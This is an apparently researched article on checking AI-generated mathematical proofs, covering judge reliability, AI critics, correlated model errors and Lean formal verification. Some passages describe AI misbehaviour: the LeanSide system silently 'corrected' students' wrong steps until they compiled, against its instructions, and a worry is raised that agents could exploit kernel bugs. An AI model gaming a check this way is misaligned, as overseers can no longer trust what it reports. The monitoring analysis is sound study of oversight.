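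The contributors had chosen the problem, knew the method and had worked out the answer in advance, all advantages that a judge of an open problem lacks. But if the researchers had trusted the original answer key, they would have marked correct answers from the model as wrong.

As a model improves, its disagreements with an answer key are more likely to involve errors in the key. Suppose 6% of a benchmark's answers are wrong and the model's mistakes never happen to match them. The key is wrong in only about 11% of disagreements if the model is right half the time, but in about 76% if the model is right 98% of the time. Marking every disagreement against the model is therefore a fair shortcut with a weak model but a bad one with a strong model, which could never score above 94% on this benchmark.

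Chandra and colleagues also cite recent work suggesting that some other physics benchmarks grade answers inaccurately. Models scored higher on the team's problems than on several of those benchmarks, even though the team thought its own problems looked more advanced. Wrong answer keys could explain part of the difference, but the team leaves the question open.

Rechecking only the cases where the expert and the model disagree misses any error they share, such as a faulty formula that both took from a published paper. If only final answers are compared, a model can also pass with a flawed argument that happens to give the right number.

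Proofs are harder to audit in this way. When two numerical answers differ, somebody has made a mistake, but a judge who rejects a correct proof because it is hard to follow may never see any sign of the error.

A judge can accept less unsound reasoning by being stricter, but will usually reject more sound reasoning too. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. Under standard instructions, the older model Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that the experts rated sound, along with 94.6% of those they rated unsound. Under harsher instructions, it accepted only 44.4% of the unsound proposals but also rejected 25.6% of the sound ones. If 30% of incoming proposals were sound, the harsher instructions would raise the share of accepted proposals that were sound only from 31% to 42%.

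### Judging research proposals, where no proof exists

A research proposal has no proof to check, and whether it is a good idea depends on results nobody has yet, so researchers can compare a judge only with other judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals in answer to research questions. For each question, four experienced safety researchers separately scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with the other's, so that it would not count as agreement when two people had only persuaded each other.

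Agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion, compared with the 50% expected by chance if there were no ties. After discussion, it was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others had simpler causes that a conversation can easily correct, such as one person misreading the proposal.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that researchers agree with the benchmark's preference on 77% of them. A stricter comparison, limited to cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs. Both figures are for relatively clear cases, so agreement on an ordinary pair would be lower.

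The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such cases models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question it was given.

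A score of 60% shows that the model's preferences differ from those of experienced researchers, but not that its judgement is worse. The researchers could share a mistaken view of which approaches are promising, and comparing their answers with each other would not reveal it. To find out, someone would have to carry out both proposals in a pair and compare the results. People seldom pursue the proposals they reject, so they rarely learn which rejections were mistakes.

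## Using several judges and giving judges AI help

Extra judges help as long as they don't all make the same mistakes, and simple formulas give the size of the benefit. The same is true of AI systems, which can act as extra judges or point out possible errors to a human judge.

### Averaging several marks

A judge's reliability, r, is the share of the variation in their marks that reflects real differences between the proofs they mark, and the rest is noise. If all judges are equally noisy and err independently, r equals the correlation between two judges' marks, so researchers can measure it without knowing the correct marks.

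Averaging the marks of k judges keeps the real differences and divides the variance of the noise by k. The Spearman–Brown formula follows:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one judge has a reliability of 0.4, three judges reach 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

| Judges | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

The first few judges add the most reliability. In Gohr and colleagues' study, the correlation between individual markers' marks was 0.49. It would rise to 0.66 with pairs of markers and 0.83 with groups of five.

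For pass-or-fail verdicts, kappa can roughly take the place of r in the formula. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced graders of graduate mathematics judged AI-written proofs for 11 graph theory problems. Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. It averaged 0.68 for proofs written from a plain prompt and 0.61 when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. By the formula, the panel of three had a reliability of about 0.86 on the first set and 0.82 on the second.

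These figures may be too optimistic, because the formula treats everything the judges have in common as real. If they all trust the same faulty reference solution, their marks will correlate strongly and the calculated reliability will be high. Let s be the standard deviation of each judge's errors and c the correlation between two judges' errors. Then

variance of the average error = s²((1 − c)/k + c)

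As k grows, the first term approaches zero, but s²c remains. If c = 0.25, averaging three judges halves the variance of a single judge, and averaging ten cuts it to about a third. Adding more judges can't bring it below a quarter, the level four independent judges would reach.

A panel can lose most of its benefit when its judges make the same errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of five or six workers per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five equally accurate judges who erred independently would have been right about 90% of the time, so the workers must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

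### Choosing a voting rule

A panel can average its judges' marks when they grade a proof out of 7, but it needs a voting rule when it has to pass or fail the proof. Suppose three independent judges each miss the flaw in 30% of flawed proofs and wrongly reject 10% of correct ones.

| Rule | Flawed proofs passed | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 30% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 21.6% | 2.8% |
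| Any objection rejects | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Only a unanimous objection rejects | 65.7% | 0.1% |

A majority vote among three judges catches only slightly more flawed proofs than one judge does, because two of the three have to notice the flaw. Rejecting a proof when any judge objects catches far more of them, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the correct proofs. If 30% of incoming proofs are correct, correct proofs make up 56% of those accepted by one judge, 66% of those accepted by majority vote and 92% of those accepted when any objection rejects.

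The strict rule depends heavily on the judges making independent errors. Suppose all three judges miss the flaws in the same 10% of flawed proofs, and each independently misses enough of the rest to miss 30% overall. The strict rule then passes 11% of flawed proofs, compared with 2.7% if all their errors were independent.

A panel can avoid many of the false rejections by checking each objection before acting on it. An objection to a proof usually names a particular step, so another judge can check that step without rereading the whole proof. This keeps most of the benefit of the strict rule, provided the second check is more reliable than the first.

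### Whether discussion finds errors

When one judge gives a 7 and another gives a 1, discussion can establish which of them is right, whereas averaging gives a 4, which neither judge believes. Discussion should work better for proofs than for most subjects, because a judge who has found a false step can often show the others a counterexample. It also clears up simple misreadings, which caused some of the disagreements among the safety researchers in Baig et al.

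But judges can also agree because one is more confident or more stubborn. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of panel in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their judges read debates between two AI systems about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Of the panel methods, weighted voting gave people the highest accuracy, which rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after.

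When panels of similar AI judges deliberated, judges in a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges in a minority with the wrong answer corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. These results are only a rough guide to experts discussing proofs, because the human participants were not experts in the topics and judges could not settle the claims with a counterexample.

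Judges have reason to record their verdicts separately before they talk, because otherwise the first speaker's mistake can spread to the others, and nobody can measure how much the judges disagreed beforehand. Even with separate verdicts, a panel that discusses only its disagreements will not look again at a flaw that everybody missed. Researchers could test whether discussion helps by planting flaws in proofs and counting how many each panel finds before and after it meets, but nobody appears to have done this.

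### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best data on the consistency of human judges, who in this project also had AI help. It contains verdicts on 5,062 AI-written proofs for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain, and flagged less than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain.

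Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. The judges passed 43% of all proofs, so if the double-graded ones were typical, kappa was about 0.80. Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each has an error rate e and they err independently,

0.904 = (1 − e)² + e²

which gives an e of about 5%.

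This is close to 4.8%, the lowest average error rate possible when two judges disagree on 9.6% of the proofs. If both judges had also missed the same flaw in another 5% of the proofs, they could still have agreed on 90.4%, but their average error rate would have been nearly 10%.

The 5% also averages over correct and flawed proofs. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most involved an error one judge had overlooked. If all of them did, and 57% of the proofs were flawed, each judge accepted about 9% of the flawed proofs, even if the judges' errors were independent. That is still a good result for competition problems, many of which came with official solutions.

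After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing judges a summary of each proof. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the summaries, which listed possible gaps and errors but gave no verdict. Judges reported that the summaries made them significantly faster and better at finding errors.

To test whether the summaries swayed the judges, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini grade the proofs too. They compared how often it agreed with the judges before and after the summaries were introduced. The rates did not differ significantly, and they concluded that the summaries had caused no bias.

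The test may have been too weak to detect a change. If the summaries helped judges notice real errors that o4-mini had found, agreement with o4-mini should have risen for that reason alone. The mix of problems also changed during the project, so showing summaries for a random half of the proofs would have been a better test. As a precaution, the researchers left out the summaries when o4-mini had already helped select the proofs.

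### AI critics

An AI critic goes further than a summary by arguing that particular steps are wrong. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise code. Contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, but were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They did report fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

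The researchers also ran the critic on answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have deferred to the critic.

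Different critics find different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserting a mistake. This is worrying for proofs, since First Proof's referees often found the crucial argument missing.

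Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when systems are pooled. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts checked 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and found that three were correct. The judge had objected to a missing case because a longer human proof included it. Another AI checker did somewhat worse in *To Err Is Human* (2025), where people confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported in published AI papers.

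False alarms at these rates are tolerable if a person can check each objection quickly. They would do more harm if every objection automatically led to rejection, especially when correct proofs are rare.

### Choosing which proofs experts read

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a system that uses AI to screen out flawed proofs and sends the rest to an expert, who decides whether each one is correct.

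Discarding a correct proof could lose a discovery, so the researchers cap the share of correct proofs that the system may reject, for example at 5%. Within that limit, it should reject as many flawed proofs as possible. If p is the share of incoming proofs that are correct, and the system passes a share S of correct proofs and F of flawed ones, then

proofs read per correct proof found = 1 + (1 − p)F / (pS)

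OSVerify separates finding an error from confirming it. A model divides the proof into parts, divides those again, and looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part. A model acting as a validator then checks each proposed error separately to determine whether it is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof. OSVerify repeats this check 16 times for each error and rejects the proof if any one error is judged fatal in enough of the repetitions.

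The design assumes that judging one specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) relies on the same assumption for work that nobody can assess in full, and its judges rule only on a particular claimed error.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with simpler rules that use 16 pass-or-fail verdicts from the same model, each on the whole proof. They chose fairly weak models to simulate problems beyond a verifier's own ability. The table shows the share of flawed proofs that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rejected when false rejections were capped at 5%.

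| Method | Putnam problems | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 16 verdicts rejects | Exceeded the cap | Exceeded the cap |
| All 16 verdicts must reject | 19.7% | 29.8% |
| Best threshold between 1 and 16 | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 62.3% |

If one First Proof solution in ten were correct, an expert without a filter would read ten solutions for every correct one. Filtering with the best voting threshold would reduce that to about seven, and filtering with the untrained version of OSVerify would reduce it to about five.

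Collecting more verdicts did not help. Increasing the number from 16 to 64 moved the share of flawed Putnam proofs rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% and left the share for First Proof unchanged. A model misses mostly the same flaws each time it judges a proof, so the panel's error rate had already stopped falling by 16 verdicts.

For these comparisons, Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test proofs, so the 5% cap isn't guaranteed to hold for other proofs. In a separate experiment, they set the threshold using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. Their statistical method gives at least 90% confidence that the system will reject no more than 5% of correct proofs, as long as new correct proofs resemble those 100. With that threshold, OSVerify rejected 2 of the 50 correct proofs in the test set and 45 of the 58 flawed ones.

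In that test, the correct proofs were official solutions and the flawed ones came from AI models, so OSVerify may have benefited from differences in style. The guarantee also may not hold for correct proofs written by AI, which are the ones a user would most want to keep.

The guarantee also covers only false rejections. The untrained version of OSVerify still passed 42% of the flawed First Proof solutions, and an expert would have to find their errors. These errors will probably be harder to find than those in the proofs it removed. An expert's false acceptance rate could therefore be higher on filtered proofs than on unfiltered ones, although fewer flawed proofs would reach the expert.

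Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revisions.

### Deference to the AI system

AI help is less useful if people stop checking for themselves. Suppose an AI critic misses 30% of flaws and a judge working alone also misses 30%. If they err independently and the judge reads every proof as carefully as before, together they miss 9%. If the judge relaxes whenever the critic finds nothing, and then misses 60% of the flaws the critic missed, they miss 18%. If the judge stops reading those proofs, they miss 30%, so the critic saves time but catches no more flaws than the judge did alone.

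People do not reliably notice when an AI judge is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the assessments wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They rarely changed their own ratings in either case, so experts can notice an error without acting on it.

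Jain and colleagues found that workers relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the AI system decided the cases where it was confident and people with this kind of evidence decided the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI system alone.

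As the workers improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. For proofs, the equivalent of plain evidence might be the exact statement of a cited theorem or the calculation behind a counterexample. Judges can also write down their own verdict before seeing the AI system's, which Jain and colleagues say can reduce over-reliance.

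### Errors that the author and the checker share

A critic is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system that wrote the proof. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make correlated errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims. Their errors had a correlation of 0.25, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims.

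In the Open Proof Corpus, OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, but between 85% and 88% of proofs by three other models. Asking the same model several times helps little. A majority vote over five runs of GPT-5 matched the human verdicts 90.8% of the time, up from 89.3% for a single run.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that did best in First Proof's June batch, which used the same OpenAI model as both author and critic. On one problem, a critic that had earlier drafts in its history accepted the solution at seven stages. Each time, a new copy without that history rejected it, and the referees later agreed that the solution was incomplete. The history had evidently made the first critic too lenient, and using a new copy removed that source of error.

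It did not remove all of them. On another problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected, although the proof relied on a claim its references did not support. When Schmitt and colleagues showed the model this proof alone, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after seeing the human solution. The critic also made the opposite mistake, rejecting every version of a solution that the referees accepted with at most minor revisions.

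Litvak's pooled results suggest that using critics from different developers should help, but those critics can still all miss the same mistake. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in a number theory paper after human readers and 12 rounds of review with Anthropic and OpenAI models had missed it.

Some mistakes come from misinterpreting the problem. Schmitt and colleagues also gave ProofCouncil open problems from working mathematicians and received expert feedback on 21 of its answers. Two of these correctly solved an easier problem than the mathematician had meant. The critic interpreted the problem the same way as the author, so it had no reason to object. Only someone who knew the intended meaning could tell that the proof answered the wrong question.

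## Formal verification and what it leaves for people to judge

Mathematicians can avoid many of these errors by having a computer check the proof, but somebody must first write it in a formal language, where every step follows exact rules. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit a paper whose proofs strictly follow this definition. AI systems now write such proofs in large numbers.

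### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. Its users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type `Nat`, for natural number. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a proof term. To check a proof, Lean checks that the term has the right type. De Moura gives a short example in his presentation *Lean*:

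```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines "n is odd" to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some k. The second line states that 3 is odd and proves it by supplying k = 1. The instruction `by decide` tells Lean to check by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the writer supplies 2 instead of 1, Lean rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, not 3.

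Longer proofs use many tactics, which are programs like `decide` that build parts of the proof term. Neither the tactics nor the AI system that chose them has to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished term.

Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Mathlib relies on three standard ones, including a version of the axiom of choice. A writer can leave a step unproved by typing the placeholder `sorry`, but it then appears in the list.

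### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel has no way of knowing what the writer meant by a definition. The following code contains a mistake:

```
def MyPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem one_prime : MyPrime 1 :=
  fun _ h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

`MyPrime` defines n as prime if its only divisors are 1 and n. This looks right but omits the condition that n must be at least 2, so 1 counts as prime. The theorem is true of `MyPrime`, and the kernel accepts it. Lean would also accept a proof that some `MyPrime` number divides every whole number, because 1 does, but that proof would not establish anything about primes.

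The example is adapted from *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny. Sonny wrote six deceptive files that all compile, and recorded what exposes each one.

| What the file does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Assumes 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | The list of axioms |
| Leaves the proof of 2 + 2 = 5 unfinished | A compiler warning and the list of axioms |
| Switches off the kernel's check | Running the stored proof through a kernel |
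| Proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system that contains only 0 | Reading the statement |
| Proves 2 + 2 = 5 after redefining the plus sign | Reading the definitions |
| Proves that 1 is prime | Reading the definition |

A wrong definition can also make a theorem false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code states Fermat's last theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement compiles but cannot be proved. A successful proof is therefore evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but not against mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

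### What "verified in Lean" can mean

Somebody who hears that a result has been verified in Lean may have three different questions in mind.

| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal theorem proved? | The kernel checks the proof term |
| Does the formal statement mean what the author claims? | Somebody reads the statement and the definitions it uses |
| Does the written proof match the formal one? | Somebody compares the two arguments |

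Lean's kernel checks only whether the formal theorem is proved. According to the Lean language reference, this check is meaningful only to someone who believes the formal statement corresponds to its informal meaning and trusts the people who wrote the imported libraries.

The kernel is also software and can contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

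The usual protection against a kernel bug is to export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers, of which there are now 36. Breitner built one checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. Once a proof has passed several of these checkers, a kernel bug is a much smaller worry than a wrong statement.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers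 the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges. Its history is the best-known case of a formal proof settling a question that referees could not. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes about mathematics, recounts that history in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026).

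In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of referees, who reportedly said after years of work that they were "99% certain" the proof was right but could not check all the computations. In 2003, with the review stalled, Hales started a project called Flyspeck to formalise the whole proof. The *Annals* published the main paper in 2005 with the referees' caveat, and Flyspeck finished in August 2014.

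The formal proof confirmed the referees' conclusion. It also removed a doubt that more refereeing probably couldn't have removed, because no person could repeat the computations by hand. The proof took eleven years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's last theorem in eleven days.

### The Riemann hypothesis: certified before anyone could read it

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function's zeros are closely connected with the distribution of the primes.

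On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A four-page note accompanied the code but did not contain the proof. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He also said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

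One day later a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. It went through four tests that Buzzard had published the week before:

- **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
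- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof, including con-leche.

Mathlib's statement says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its definition in Lean produces a number there that nobody chose. Fukui reports that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the risk in an early version of the statement. If the number had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false only because of how Lean fills in the missing value. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, whose *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*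 (2025) describes the formal statement, showed that the number is about −0.98. The current statement still includes the condition s ≠ 1. People examined the statement this carefully before there was a proof to check.

A critic named Nielsen objected that one condition in Alpöge's code, apparently meant to express a geometric property, is defined as "True". Nielsen concluded that the code proves only a tautology. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive to test this, which took 52 hours on 20 processor cores. He confirmed that the condition is defined as "True" and that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms.

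But a trivial condition inside a proof, such as 2 = 2, does no harm if the remaining steps establish the conclusion, and the kernel checks that they do. Nielsen's objection would be fatal if the trivial definition appeared in the theorem's statement, as `MyPrime` does, but here the statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

Readable accounts of the Riemann hypothesis proof came later. On 25 November, a rewrite cut the code to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its original length. A 265-page guide reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians are still working out why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

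Torres notes that at about the same time, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with the draft. They had to search Masullo's argument for errors, whereas nobody had to read Alpöge's to know that its conclusion was right.

### Navier–Stokes: a proved theorem and a mismatched manuscript

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. In their survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang and colleagues report that AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and that the formalisation took another 17.

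The theorem is proved, but people disagree about whether it answers the question mathematicians cared about. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the version with a force as less interesting and probably much easier than the version without one. The proof seems eligible for the problem's million-dollar prize, but only through what Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls a controversial loophole. Lean can't settle this disagreement because the disagreement is about which statement to prove.

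Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argue that it does not formalise the proof in the manuscript. To illustrate the problem, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct one without being asked, so the Lean proof compiled even though the proof it was supposed to translate was wrong.

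They found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof by comparing the manuscript with the code. In one, the manuscript estimates the first m derivatives of one function from bounds on m + 4 derivatives of another function, F, while the Lean proof needs m + 5. The extra derivative changes how fast the terms shrink in the argument's central infinite sum, where k runs over pairs of integers. They shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the manuscript and roughly like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in Lean.

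This mismatch looks harmless for the theorem, because such a sum converges for any power above 2 and F has derivatives of every order. But the Lean code does not prove the sharper estimate as printed, so a mathematician who wanted to use it would have to check the manuscript's argument. The other mismatch is larger. The Lean proof uses a different method and derives a different bound on the effect of pressure than the manuscript does, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

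They do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. They conclude that it needs the same refereeing as any other paper, which seems right. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. In its defence, a team can change an argument while formalising it without affecting the result. But OpenAI described its code as formalising "the results presented in" the manuscript, and a reader could easily take that to include the intermediate estimates.

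Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular paper faithfully and comparing the two versions line by line.

In November Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without a force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared, nobody had checked the proof independently and its numerical part was still unreleased. Outsiders therefore could not yet run the same tests on this proof that they had run on the Riemann proof.

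### How much of OpenAI's October release was checked

OpenAI's 372 results from October came as 722 manuscripts. An internal model had produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems.

According to Buzzard's post on Xena, around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the manuscript. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and seems to have released some formalisations before they were complete.

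When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically run his four tests on the rest. He had no reason to expect failures, but a reader can't tell from the phrase "comes with Lean code" which theorem the kernel accepted.

The three manuscripts withdrawn because of a sign error had no Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formalisation prevents such errors. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, three manuscripts chosen at random would all have lacked it about one time in six.

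### How often translation changes the meaning

Autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by an AI system, can go wrong in the statement or in the proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of an AI system's formalisations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. The paper gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translator can easily omit the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the formal statement false because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum.

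How a translator treats mistakes matters most for grading. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts compared the translations with the originals.

| Students' steps | Number | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

The system was about ten times as likely to mistranslate a wrong step as a right one. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, so a faithful translation would not compile. The system revised its translation until it compiled, and this corrected the student's mistake, although the system had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when that meaning was wrong. A grader who passed every step that compiled would probably have accepted those 12, about a tenth of all the incorrect steps.

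Formalisation can expose a gap if nobody repairs the proof along the way. Fukui had submitted a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine distinct square numbers. A reviewer thought it very unlikely to be correct and suggested formalising it. Fukui spent several months doing so, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and found that one step did not follow. The manuscript had shown that a certain polynomial is not the square of another polynomial, but the argument needed the polynomial never to take a square value. The second claim does not follow from the first. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Fukui identified the mistake himself, after Lean required him to state the missing claim as a separate hypothesis and he saw that he had never proved it.

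### Checking the author's own argument

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that check statistics papers and are designed to prevent silent repairs. One agent translates a theorem into Lean, and another compares the translation with the paper before the proving agent starts. The software then records a fingerprint of the statement so that any later change can be detected. The proving agent must follow the paper's own proof and stop at any step that fails, even if it could find another route.

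Each result in the paper receives one of four verdicts: verified, verified assuming certain cited results hold, problem found, or unfinished. Those cited results are listed by name, so a person knows what is left to check.

In a demonstration, one lemma was that x² ≥ x for every real number x, supposedly because x and x − 1 always have the same sign. The prover could not justify the claim about signs. Another agent then proved in Lean that the lemma is false by taking x = 1/2, and a third confirmed that the statement disproved in Lean was the lemma as printed.

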